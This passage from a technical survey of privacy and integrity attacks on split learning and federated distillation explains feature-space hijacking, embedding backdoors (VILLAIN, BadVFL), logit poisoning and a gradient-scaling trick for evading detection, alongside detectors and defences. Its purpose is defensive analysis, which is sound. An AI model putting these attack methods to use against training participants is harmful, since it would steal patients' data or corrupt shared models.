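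5. **Repeat the membership test for small datasets.** With 50 non-members, a 1 per cent false-positive rate is half a patient. A hospital like Cologne, with 157 patients, would need to combine results from many training runs with different patients left out.
6. **Try to produce likenesses if a class represents one person or a small group.** Compare the results with what the server could make from public pictures alone, and with the same attack on a model that never saw the private pictures.
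7. **Copy the model twice.** Train one copy on the client's logits and another on the consensus. Compare how accurate each copy is and how often it agrees with the client's model, including on its mistakes. The difference between the two copies shows how much the client's individual logits gave away.

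## Checking whether the server is steering the clients' training

A split learning client applies whatever gradient the server returns, without seeing the objective behind it. Suppose the server in the toy skin-cancer example returned (0, 1) for every patient. The client's layer would learn to make the second number in the embedding smaller, regardless of the effect on the predictions, even though the client's own arithmetic would be correct.

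In federated averaging, a client can test the whole model before training on it. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) propose a check that flags suspicious models at this point. A split learning client, however, depends on the server even for test results.

### Feature-space hijacking

Pasquini and colleagues showed how a malicious server could use this control to recover private images. The server needs only unlabelled public images, and doesn't even have to know the clients' task. It drops the agreed task and trains three networks of its own:

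- The pilot network f̃ turns public images into embeddings of the same size as the client's.
- The inverse network f̃⁻¹ turns those embeddings back into images.
- The discriminator D estimates the probability that an embedding came from the pilot network rather than the client. It replaces the server's layers of the agreed model.

In the setup phase, the server trains the pilot and inverse networks together until they reproduce the public images. At the same time, it trains the discriminator to tell the two sources of embeddings apart, and returns to the client the gradient of

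L = ln(1 − D(f(x)))

where f is the client's layers and x a private image. If the discriminator gives the client's embedding a probability of 0.1, this loss is −0.11. At 0.9 it is −2.30. Reducing the loss therefore makes the client's embeddings look more like the pilot network's. In the inference phase, the server applies the inverse network to the client's embeddings and gets approximate copies of the private images.

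In the toy example, the pilot network might copy its inputs. A successful attack would move the client's layer from computing the sum and difference, (3, 1), towards copying the measurements, (2, 1), which the server could then read directly. The discriminator compares whole collections of embeddings, so it doesn't guarantee that each image's embedding matches the one the pilot network would produce. In practice, the embeddings matched closely enough for the server to recover images.

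### How well it works

Pasquini and colleagues attacked networks training on handwritten digits, clothing, handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) and celebrity portraits (CelebA). The attack needed about 1,000 setup steps for the digits and clothing, 2,000 for the characters and 3,000 for the portraits. With 64 images in a batch, 1,000 steps is slightly more than one epoch of the digits.

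*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) used structural similarity to measure how well an undisturbed attack recovered images. The attack recovered digits best, with an average score of 0.85, followed by clothing at 0.68, CIFAR-10 at 0.52 and CIFAR-100 at 0.23.

Moving the cut deeper slowed the attack but barely affected the final reconstructions, whereas it makes passive attacks noticeably less accurate. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that the client networks in these tests were unusually wide for such small images, which makes embeddings easier to invert.

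The public images don't have to match the private ones closely. Portraits from a collection with a different mix of ages and ethnicities worked nearly as well as other CelebA portraits. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the public set, the server could still reconstruct that digit, usually with only slightly more error. They recovered images from a set of 10,015 skin-lesion photographs using a separate public set of 900. They warn that such images could identify patients but didn't test whether anyone could match a lesion to a person.

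To extract only one fact about each image, a server can replace the inverse network with a classifier for that fact, provided it has public images labelled accordingly. This version of the attack identified the sex of the person in a portrait with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and took fewer steps than full reconstruction. In a set of photographs of 40 people, it identified the person in every private photograph. A hospital's server might use the same method to extract a patient characteristic unrelated to the agreed prediction.

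Keeping the labels at the client doesn't stop the attack, because the attack doesn't use labels. In U-shaped split learning, the server can send arbitrary numbers to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and return the discriminator's gradient to the client's front layers. SplitFed is vulnerable too, since the main server still sends each client its gradients.

### What hijacking leaves behind

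SDAR, the passive attack, also uses a discriminator to compare embeddings, but the server trains its stand-in to resemble the client's layers, whereas in hijacking it trains the client's layers to resemble its own network. According to Khan and Michalas, active attacks generally give the attacker more control but are easier to detect than passive ones.

Hijacking leaves a trace in the gradients. For an honest two-class model, the gradient at the logit is p − y, which depends on the label y. For the hijacking loss, if ℓ is the discriminator's logit and D = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), the gradient is

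∂L/∂ℓ = −D

which doesn't contain the label at all. If D is 0.3, the gradient is −0.3 whether or not the patient's cancer progressed.

Pasquini and colleagues expected clients to find detection difficult. A falling loss proves little, because in U-shaped split learning the client computes the loss from numbers the server supplies. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) tried another obvious check, fitting a simple classifier to the client's embeddings to see whether its accuracy was suspiciously low. On handwritten digits, the classifier scored 92.1 per cent after honest training and 91.5 per cent after training on random labels. On CIFAR-10, it scored slightly higher after the random labels. Even badly trained layers can keep enough information about an image to classify it.

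Checks on the gradients themselves have been much more successful, which supports Zhu and colleagues' view that hijacking is easy to detect. But the same researchers also found that SDAR recovers images almost as well as hijacking does. A server using SDAR sends correct gradients, so if a server passes every check below, the client has evidence against hijacking but not against SDAR.

### SplitGuard: sending some false labels

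SplitGuard tests whether the server's gradients respond to the labels:

1. The client lets the first 20 to 100 batches pass, because an untrained model reacts similarly to any label.
2. From then on, it gives about one batch in ten random labels and otherwise treats it normally.
3. It records the gradients for its own first layer from these batches, but doesn't apply them.
4. It divides the gradients from ordinary batches at random into two groups, to see how much honest gradients differ by chance.

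In the toy classifier, a false label changes an honest server's gradient from (−0.27, 0.54) to (0.73, −1.46), which is 2.7 times as long and points in the opposite direction. A hijacking server would return the same gradient for both labels.

The method combines direction and length in one score. Let F be the gradients from mislabelled batches, R those from ordinary batches, and R₁ and R₂ the two random groups. For any two sets, θ is the angle in radians between their sums and d is the difference between their average lengths. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the client computes

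S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e^(−7S)).

Suppose the gradients from mislabelled batches differ from the ordinary ones by 1.5 radians (86 degrees) in angle and 1.0 in length, while the two ordinary groups differ by 0.3 radians and 0.1 in length. Then S is (1.5 − 0.03)/1.1 = 1.34 and the score is 0.9999. If the server were hijacking the training, the gradients from mislabelled batches would differ from the ordinary ones only by chance. If both comparisons gave differences of 0.3 radians and 0.1 in length, S would be 0 and the score would be 0.5.

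Erdoğan and colleagues set the alarm at 0.9 and compared several rules for using it. The fast rule raises an alarm at the first low score. The voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are low. Both caught the attack in every run. The table shows how often they wrongly accused an honest server and how much of the first epoch passed before they detected an attack:

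| Dataset | Fast rule, false alarms | Fast rule, time to alarm | Voting rule, false alarms | Voting rule, time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Clothing | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

Some of the fast rule's times are earlier than the batch at which checking began, so Erdoğan and colleagues probably counted from that batch.

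False alarms are more common on harder tasks because the model takes longer to start learning. A model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 per cent makes an equally large error whichever label it receives, so a low score can mean that it is too early to judge.

By the time the fast rule raised an alarm, the server had recovered little more than noise. The voting rule took longer, but the CIFAR reconstructions still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals. The digits were clearer after the same number of batches, so the voting rule is riskier on simple images, but the fast rule gives few false alarms on them.

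The server can't identify the false labels, so it trains its own layers on them. This had no consistent effect on accuracy after three epochs. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.3 per cent when every label in the selected batches was randomised, compared with 64.2 per cent without SplitGuard. SplitGuard increased the time per epoch from 20 to 24 seconds.

### Gradients Scrutinizer: comparing gradients by class

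In *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) designed Gradients Scrutinizer to check the server without interfering with training. The method looks for the similarity between same-class gradients that Liu and Lyu used to infer labels, and treats it as a sign of an honest server.

For each batch, the client computes the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients and sorts the pairs into same-label and different-label sets. It then takes three measurements:

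- The gap G is the average similarity of same-label pairs minus that of different-label pairs.
- The fitting error E measures how erratically the two averages change from step to step. The client fits a smooth curve to each and measures the deviations, which tend to be larger under hijacking because training against a discriminator is less stable.
- The overlap V is the share of the two sets' combined range that they have in common, after removing outliers.

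With the published settings, the detection score is

1/(1 + e^(−6(A − 0.8))), where A = G^0.8 · [−ln(9E + e⁻³)] · [−ln(0.1V + e⁻¹)]

An honest server should produce a large gap (G), a small error (E) and little overlap (V). Suppose same-label pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and different-label pairs 0.3, so G is 0.5. If E is 0.01 and V is 0.2, the score is 0.84. If hijacking changes the averages to 0.62 and 0.60, with E at 0.05 and V at 0.9, the score is 0.01, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.49.

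Fu, Ma and colleagues chose the settings on clothing photographs and tested them on digits, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The client started scoring at step 50 and needed ten scores to decide, so step 59 was the earliest it could decide. It detected hijacking at that step on all four datasets, long before the attack had recovered anything meaningful.

Honest and hijacked training gave clearly different scores in these tests. But the evidence is a set of score curves for each setting, with no false-alarm rate to compare with SplitGuard's. The scores were less reliable in batches of 16 images, because small batches contain few same-label pairs, and on digits with an uneven mix of classes. The method still detected the attack in both cases.

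### SplitOut: looking for unusual gradients

SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer both have several settings that someone must choose. SplitOut instead compares the server's gradients with examples of honest ones, which the client makes itself:

1. The client builds its own copy of the whole network and trains it briefly on about 1 per cent of its data, which is seven batches for CIFAR-10.
2. It saves the gradients that reach its front layers.
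3. During real training, it checks whether each gradient from the server is an outlier compared with the saved ones.
4. It stops if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

The outlier test, called the local outlier factor, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. In simplified form, a point's density is 1 divided by its average distance from its nearest neighbours, and the factor is

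(average density of the neighbours) / (density of the point)

If the saved gradients are typically 2 units from their neighbours, their density is 0.5. A new gradient 2.1 units away has a density of 0.48 and a factor of 1.05, which is normal. One 6 units away has a density of 0.17 and a factor of 3. The check works because honest gradients lie close together, while hijacking gradients are spread out.

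In 100 runs per dataset, SplitOut detected every hijacking attack after 1.1 to 1.3 per cent of the first epoch, or about ten batches. It can't detect an attack sooner because its decision is a vote over ten gradients. It never flagged an honest server on the digit or clothing datasets, but it did in 2 per cent of runs on CIFAR-10 and 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. Using more data for the saved gradients reduced those rates to zero. In every run, SplitOut also detected an attack in which the server uses the same kind of control to plant a backdoor in the client's layers.

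Training a copy of the whole network defeats part of the purpose of split learning. Hospitals could probably manage it for a few batches, but many phones and smart meters couldn't. The client also needs to know roughly what the server's layers look like. When the client's copy was a smaller network than the real one, SplitOut still detected every attack. But with 75 per cent of the data saved for comparison, it wrongly flagged 4 per cent of honest servers on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on CIFAR-100.

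### Using the checks

All three methods need the client to have labels, so the platform in the advertising example can't use any of them as designed. Small clients may also have too little data. SplitOut used seven batches of 64 images for CIFAR-10, or 448 in total, so a hospital with 214 images would need smaller batches or repeated passes over its data.

A client should respond to an alarm by pausing training and investigating. If one server in 100 is malicious, and a check catches every malicious server but also flags 11 per cent of honest ones, about 11 of every 12 alarms will be false. Before training, a client that knows the network's design can simulate honest and dishonest servers on its own data, choose a threshold, and measure how often the check is wrong.

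A server that raises no alarm may also be dishonest, since *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that malicious servers can escape at least some of these checks. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues also warn that all three methods were designed for attacks that begin at the start of training. SplitOut's saved gradients come from a barely trained network, so honest gradients from later epochs might look unusual.

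A stronger approach is to make the server prove that it followed the protocol. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (2025) proposes that each party supply a zero-knowledge proof that it did its part of the computation correctly, without revealing its data. Such a proof could rule out the server substituting a different training objective, but it wouldn't stop SDAR, because the server follows the protocol in that attack.

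### What a client can verify in federated distillation

A federated distillation client computes its own loss and gradients, and it has a complete model that it can test. If distillation uses a public dataset, the client also never sends the output for a private example, unless the server has inserted one into that dataset. The server therefore can't use feature-space hijacking directly, but it controls the consensus that clients learn from and usually chooses the public examples for each round.

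| What the client wants to know | Can it check alone? |
|---|---|
| Do the public examples come from the agreed dataset? | Yes, if it kept a copy from before training |
| Did the server choose this round's examples fairly? | No, unless everyone derives the choice from an agreed random seed |
| Does the consensus improve its model? | Yes, by testing on private examples it left out of training |
| Is the consensus correct for the public examples? | Only if they have trustworthy labels |
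| Is the consensus the true average of all clients' logits? | No |
| Did every client receive the same consensus? | No, but clients can compare copies |

A fall in accuracy doesn't prove misconduct, because a correct average can also harm a client with unusual data. A client also can't work out the correct average from its own logits. In the earlier example, Cologne sent (2, 1) for a slide and the true average was also (2, 1). If the server returned (3, 0) instead, Cologne could calculate that Bonn's and Munich's logits would have to add up to (7, −1), but it couldn't know that they actually add up to (4, 2).

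The hospitals could check the average by showing each other their logits, but this would expose the information they want to protect. In designs that use a plain average, secure aggregation could avoid this. Each hospital would also send its masked values to the others, signed so that the server couldn't alter them on the way, and each could then check the total without seeing anyone else's real values. With ten clients and 5,000 public images, each client would download about 1.8 megabytes of extra data per round.

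*SVAFD* (2025) develops a fuller protocol in which clients encode their logits, share them and carry out part of the aggregation themselves. It argues that earlier verification methods either require too much work from clients or fail if the server colludes with some of them. *PRoVeFL* (2026), designed for schemes that share model updates, splits coordination among two or more servers. It aims to detect a server that drops or alters clients' updates, but assumes that at least one server is honest. Verifying the aggregation doesn't show that the clients' contributions were honest, since a correctly computed average includes any false logits they send.

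## Keeping dishonest clients from corrupting the joint model

The damage a dishonest client can do depends on how directly its messages enter the joint model. In federated averaging, they enter it unchanged. If Cologne and Bonn send 0.8 and 0.4 for some weight, Munich can make the average −5 by sending −16.2, since (0.8 + 0.4 − 16.2)/3 = −5. Munich needs to know the other two values to hit −5 exactly, but almost any huge number would ruin the model.

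| Protocol | What a dishonest client can falsify | How this reaches the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Every weight | The server averages the weights into the model |
| Split learning | Embeddings, and labels if the client holds them | The server's layers train on them |
| Split learning with common front layers | The front layers as well | The next client copies them, or a second server averages them |
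| Federated distillation | Predictions for public examples | Other models train to match the consensus |

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, tried crude attacks on federated averaging and on a form of distillation in which the server trains a model on the clients' average probabilities. Federated averaging collapsed when a tenth of the clients sent random weights. With distillation, accuracy fell only from 80.2 to 76.9 per cent when nine of 20 clients voted for random classes. However, random votes are a mild attack, and better-designed attacks do far more harm.

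### Backdoors through embeddings

A model with a backdoor works normally until a trigger appears in its input, then gives the answer the attacker chose. In split learning, a client can plant a backdoor without controlling any labels.

A bank and a retailer might jointly train a model to predict who will repay a loan. The bank runs the server and holds the labels. A dishonest retailer adds the same faint pattern to the embeddings of some customers who did repay. Every label is still correct, but the bank's layers learn that the pattern predicts repayment. The retailer can later add the pattern to the embedding of a customer who is unlikely to repay, and the model will probably approve the loan.

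The VILLAIN attack works this way. The client first has to find out which examples have the label it wants. The label attacks described earlier can often do this with a few known labels. BadVFL also starts by inferring labels, but it changes the client's input features instead of the finished embeddings. It chooses examples of one class, puts a trigger in the features that matter most to the model, and moves the examples' embeddings towards another class.

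Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, tested both attacks with four clients, one of them malicious. Each client held a different part of every image, and the attacker altered only 1 per cent of the embeddings. Attack success is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. All figures are percentages:

| Attack and dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Clean accuracy, SecureSplit | Attack success, SecureSplit |
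|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 76 | 85 | 6 |
| VILLAIN, handwritten digits | 97 | 92 | 96 | 2 |
| BadVFL, CIFAR-10 | 80 | 47 | 85 | 4 |
| BadVFL, handwritten digits | 94 | 70 | 97 | 3 |

An operator can't rely on test accuracy to find a backdoor, because an undefended model with one can still classify 97 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. Defences borrowed from federated averaging helped only a little. For example, when extreme values were discarded before averaging, the VILLAIN attack still succeeded 57 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. VFLIP, an earlier defence for this setting, reduced that to 17 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 76 per cent.

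Planting a backdoor is even easier in basic split learning between hospitals with different patients, because each client supplies its own labels and can send false ones.

### How SecureSplit filters embeddings

SecureSplit runs on the server in every training round. After joining the clients' embeddings for each example, the server does the following:

1. It compresses the embeddings to two numbers each with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together.
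2. It expands them again with a polynomial transformation, which exaggerates small differences.
3. It takes the median of each number across all examples, which gives a central point.
4. It finds the smallest radius R around that point that contains at least half of the examples.
5. It enlarges the radius and discards every example outside it.

The enlarged radius is

R · (1 + 1/(α + σ))

where σ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and α is a setting, 1.5 by default. If σ is 0.5, the radius grows by half. If σ is 8.5, it grows by only a tenth, because a large variance suggests that someone has altered the embeddings.

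The transformation matters more than the radius. When Dou and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to the original embeddings, the VILLAIN attack still succeeded 67 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

They also designed an attack for a client that knows how the filter works. The attack searches for the strongest trigger that stays inside the radius. It succeeded 8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, or 14 per cent when three of eight clients were malicious. These low rates are encouraging, but the attack adjusts only the trigger's strength, and an attacker who also adapted its shape might do better.

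SecureSplit assumes that most embeddings are honest. It also measures the distance of every embedding from one central point, whatever its class, so honest examples of a rare class could fall outside the radius because they are unusual. The four test datasets have classes of roughly equal size, so the experiments don't test this. A model for a rare disease would need a separate test that counts how many patients the filter removes from each class.

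Dou and colleagues report that the filter adds little running time. It is less clear whether the filter reduces accuracy when every client is honest, because all their comparisons involve an attack. The rise from 84 to 85 per cent in those comparisons may mean that the filter removed harmful examples. The tests also used batches of 5,000 examples, and a hospital with 214 slides would give the filter far fewer points from which to find the centre.

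The method doesn't need labels, so it can also protect U-shaped split learning. With ten clients, two of them malicious, it reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 94 to 4 per cent. SafeSplit, a defence designed for clients that take turns, reduced it to 32 per cent.

### How ProtoGuard-SL uses the labels

*ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) filters the embeddings of each class separately, so the server must hold the labels. The server takes the median embedding of each class as its prototype. It then computes each embedding's cosine similarity to every prototype and compares these similarities with those typical of the embedding's class.

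Suppose embeddings labelled "progresses" typically have a similarity of 0.9 to the "progresses" prototype and 0.2 to the other prototype. An honest embedding with similarities of 0.85 and 0.25 is 0.07 away from that pattern. An embedding that carries a trigger might have similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.42 away.

The server ranks the embeddings in each class by this distance s and calculates

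p = (number in the class with a distance of at least s, plus 1) / (number in the class, plus 1)

The rule keeps an embedding if p is greater than α, which is 0.5 by default. In a class of 99, it keeps 50 embeddings and discards 49, even if every client is honest. The discarded embeddings come from the least typical examples, which in medicine may be the patients most important to train on.

On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the VILLAIN attack's success rate from 92 to 6 per cent and BadVFL's from 89 to 3. Clean accuracy rose from 80 to 83 per cent under VILLAIN and from 79 to 84 under BadVFL. On bank-marketing records, VILLAIN's success rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent. These comparisons don't include training with only honest clients.

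With a gentler filter, which set α at 0.3 and discarded about 30 per cent of each class, VILLAIN still succeeded 68 per cent of the time, although the attacker had altered only 5 per cent of the embeddings. This is possibly because VILLAIN alters only examples of its target class. If CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, 5 per cent of all the embeddings is half of one class, so the server would have to discard at least half of that class to remove them all. With half the class altered, the prototype is also barely safe, since a median fails once altered embeddings outnumber honest ones. With α at 0.9, the filter left too little data and accuracy fell to 57 per cent.

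It is hard to say which of the two filters is better, because Shui and colleagues didn't include SecureSplit in their comparison and the attacks differed in strength between the two papers. Without a defence, VILLAIN succeeded 76 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 in one paper and 92 per cent in the other.

### A client that draws out other clients' data

A malicious client may try to obtain other clients' data rather than corrupt the model. Pasquini and colleagues showed that one client in U-shaped split learning can produce likenesses of a class whose data only other clients hold, even when the server is honest.

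The client trains an image generator, using the joint model's confidence that a generated image belongs to the target class as a measure of progress. The client computes the loss with labels it chooses, so it can work out how to change the image to raise that confidence.

The client also corrupts the joint model to get better images. In alternate steps, it submits generated images under a false label. To distinguish these images from real members of the target class, the model has to learn finer details of that class from the honest clients, and the generator can then learn those details from the model.

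The server updates its layers at every step, including the steps meant only to train the generator. The dishonest client therefore multiplies its gradient by 0.00001 before sending it, so that the server's layers barely change, and multiplies the returned gradient by 100,000 to restore its size. A server could watch for tiny gradients, but an honest client also sends them when the model already classifies a batch with confidence.

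Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 steps against ten honest clients, on handwritten digits and on face photographs. The generator produced recognisable images that, like the portraits made from logits, were typical examples of the target classes. They show only selected images and report no measured error, so the evidence is weaker than that for the server's attacks.

### False votes in federated distillation

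A dishonest client in federated distillation can send any predictions it likes. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called FDLA that rearranges a client's real predictions. It gives the most likely class the lowest score and moves every other class up one place. If the client's model rates a picture as 70 per cent likely to be a cat, 25 per cent a dog and 5 per cent a ship, the client reports 70 per cent for dog, 25 for ship and 5 for cat. The other clients then learn from confident predictions that are wrong but plausible.

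They tested it with 50 clients on two distillation schemes in which clients share predictions for their own private examples. These are the accuracies in per cent for one of the schemes, called FD:

| Dataset and attack | No attackers | 10% of clients | 20% of clients | 30% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, FDLA | 78.71 | 71.11 | 65.30 | 58.20 |
| House numbers, all scores set to zero | 78.71 | 72.35 | 65.78 | 55.36 |
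| CIFAR-10, FDLA | 52.53 | 49.04 | 44.82 | 39.60 |
| CIFAR-10, random scores | 52.53 | 48.99 | 44.94 | 40.72 |

FDLA, which carefully rearranges a client's prediction scores, did hardly more harm than sending random numbers. On house-number images, with 30 per cent of clients attacking, it did less harm than sending zeros. A client with a software fault could therefore do as much damage as a deliberate attacker. Checking for constant or random predictions is easy and worth doing, but it wouldn't catch FDLA, whose scores have the same range as honest ones.

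Later attacks give the attacker more control. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) lets the attacker set how confident the wrong answers are. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) targets schemes that use a public dataset. The attacker first collects logits to learn the usual pattern of scores for each class, then shuffles the scores according to a table that makes the result as uninformative as possible.

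### How five clients' votes respond to a false one

Suppose five clients classify a public slide. Four honest clients give "progresses" probabilities of 60, 75, 80 and 85 per cent, which average 75. The fifth client lies. If clients send probabilities, the lowest it can go is zero. If they send raw logits, it can send any number, such as −100 for the difference between the two classes' logits. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. The second row shows the combined logit as a probability:

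| What clients send | Mean of the honest four | Mean of all five | Median of all five | Trimmed mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 75% | 60% | 75% | 72% |
| Logits | 76% | Almost 0% | 75% | 72% |

With probabilities, the false vote moves the mean by 15 points but doesn't change the predicted class. With logits, it decides the result alone.

Roux and colleagues express this limit as a formula. If a share α of the clients is dishonest, the average prediction is

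Ȳ = (1 − α) · Ȳ_honest + α · Ȳ_dishonest

Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 apart, so if a fraction α of the clients is dishonest, they can move the average by at most √2 · α. For one client in five, that is 0.28. The resulting error in the server's gradient is at most proportional to α, but the constant depends on the network and the data, so this doesn't give a limit on lost accuracy. Raw logits can be any distance apart, so dishonest clients can move the average of logits by any amount. FedMD's clients send logits, so an operator worried about dishonest clients could have the server convert the logits to probabilities or cap them before averaging.

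The median and trimmed mean have limits too. If the client that voted 85 also switches to zero, the median falls to 60 per cent. The trimmed mean falls to 45 per cent because it discards only one of the two false votes. Like Cronus, both methods could also ignore the fifth client if it were honest and right.

With three or more classes, taking the median of each class separately can give probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. If three clients predict (60, 30, 10), (10, 60, 30) and (30, 10, 60) per cent, the median for every class is 30, and the total is 90. The trimmed mean can have the same problem. The server could rescale the result, but Roux and colleagues left the per-class median and the trimmed mean out of their tests. They used the geometric median, which is the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions.

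### How well Cronus resists

Chang and colleagues compared Cronus, which leaves out outlying predictions, with several ways of combining weights. Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours, and Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and then averages the middle values. They tested each method with the largest number of dishonest clients it is supposed to tolerate, except the plain mean, which faced one. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients:

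| Method | What clients send | Dishonest clients | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Weights | 1 | 88.4% | 11.3% |
| Median | Weights | 15 | 89.1% | 15.1% |
| Krum | Weights | 13 | 84.5% | 18.0% |
| Bulyan | Weights | 4 | 89.0% | 75.6% |
| Cronus | Probabilities | 15 | 80.1% | 78.0% |

With one dishonest client, the plain mean was about as accurate as guessing, which would score 10 per cent. Cronus lost 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 1.6 points on three other datasets. (One passage of the paper gives the CIFAR-10 loss as 4.8 points, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Bulyan came close to Cronus on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better on handwritten digits, at 94.1 per cent against 93.7. On house numbers, however, Bulyan fell to 15.5 per cent, while Cronus scored 89.8.

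Cronus benefits from having few numbers to check. An attacker can defeat Krum or Bulyan by changing many weights slightly, so that no single change looks suspicious. If each of d numbers is off by the same small amount, the total distance grows with √d. That distance is about 165 times larger for ResNet-20's 274,042 weights than for ten class probabilities. Honest clients also tend to agree more about predictions than about weights, which makes false predictions easier to spot.

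However, these attacks either altered the training labels or came from research on weights. Roux and colleagues later designed two attacks specifically for predictions. In one, the dishonest clients all vote for the class that the honest clients consider least likely. In the other, they vote for the class least similar to the honest clients' choice. With nine dishonest clients out of 20, accuracy on CINIC-10 was as follows, compared with 80.2 per cent when all clients were honest:

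| Attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Least likely class | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Least similar class | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Cronus lost up to 14 points, far more than in its original tests. It evaluates each public example separately and carries nothing over between rounds. ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, does better because it uses all of a client's predictions and takes earlier rounds into account. Each round, it scores how far the client's predictions stand out and multiplies the client's weight in the average by e^(−score).

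An attacker can also have each dishonest client copy whichever honest prediction would do the most harm for a given example, so that its votes never look extreme. Against such attacks, ExpGuard's accuracy fell to about 73 per cent, slightly below that of the plain mean. A robust method can therefore do worse than no defence when the attacker knows how it works.

The attackers in these tests had a large advantage because they saw every honest client's predictions before sending their own. If the server kept individual predictions confidential, the attackers would have to guess them, though they could use their own models to do so. The honest clients' data was evenly divided. With uneven data, their predictions would differ more, making it harder to separate them from the attackers'. This may partly explain why 10 per cent of clients did so much harm in the tests by Tang and colleagues, where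 clients had uneven data.

### Inspecting messages or hiding them

ExpGuard, Krum and the medians need to compare individual messages, as Cronus does, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation either. If Munich masks a logit of −100, the server gets only a random-looking number from Munich and a strange total, which can show that something went wrong but not which client caused it.

Even the limit on probabilities holds only if the server can check each value. A dishonest client could mask −100 where the protocol calls for a number between 0 and 1, and the server would add it to the total without detecting the error. To prevent this, clients would have to attach a zero-knowledge proof that each masked value lies in the allowed range. The proof would restore the limit on each client's influence, but it wouldn't detect a false value within the range.

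In split learning, the server sees every embedding anyway, so filtering them gives it no new information.

Another approach is to make the messages safe to inspect. Chang and colleagues had clients train with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one example can affect the model. The server could then inspect each client's predictions and apply Cronus as usual. On house numbers with 32 honest clients, this scored 85.8 per cent, and 83.1 per cent under the worst attack. Federated averaging with the same protection scored 65.7 and 4.5 per cent, respectively.

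So one scheme can offer both protections, but a client that trained alone without noise scored 87 per cent, which makes joining pointless. The privacy guarantee was also weak. Its ε was 15.4, which under the basic definition means that one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e^15.4, or almost five million.

Inspecting messages may also fail to reveal what a model will learn from them. Fenoglio and colleagues showed in an experiment that random numbers can pass on a preference. A dishonest participant might be able to pass on something harmful in the same way, and a person reading the numbers would probably see nothing wrong. Fenoglio and colleagues leave attacks by participants for later research.

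## Choosing protections and measuring their cost

A server that can inspect clients' messages for signs of cheating can also search them for private data. Clients can limit what it finds by adding noise, sending less or hiding the messages. Each of these protections reduces accuracy, increases traffic or requires more computing time.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one example can change what a client releases. Let M be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

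Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. This also limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members can find at most about 2.7 per cent of members if ε is 1, and 20 per cent if ε is 3. Once ε passes about 4.6, the guarantee no longer rules out finding nearly all of them.

DP-SGD trains a network with this guarantee by changing each step:

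1. The client computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It adds the gradients up and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
4. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

Anything the client later computes from the weights has the same guarantee, as long as the calculation doesn't use the private data again.

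### Why private training covers logits but not embeddings

Suppose Munich trains its classifier with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and runs it on public slides. Its patients affect the logits only through the weights, so ε stays at 1 however many slides the server chooses, even if the server adds one because it suspects that Munich trained on it. Training on the consensus doesn't raise ε either, because that step uses only public slides and messages the clients have already sent. Each new round of private training does raise it, so Munich should look at the total over all rounds.

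The guarantee is easy to lose. If Munich withholds logits for public slides that match its own, the gaps in its reply depend on its private data. Clients that average their predictions over private examples of each class, as Jeong and colleagues proposed, also use that data again after training. Clients using DP-SGD also need an alternative to batch normalisation, whose running averages come straight from private batches.

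An embedding has no such protection, because the client computes it directly from a private example. The toy layer turns a patient's measurements, 2 and 1, into (3, 1) whether or not it was trained on that patient, and a server that has the layer's parameters can recover the measurements. The client therefore has to add noise to the embedding itself.

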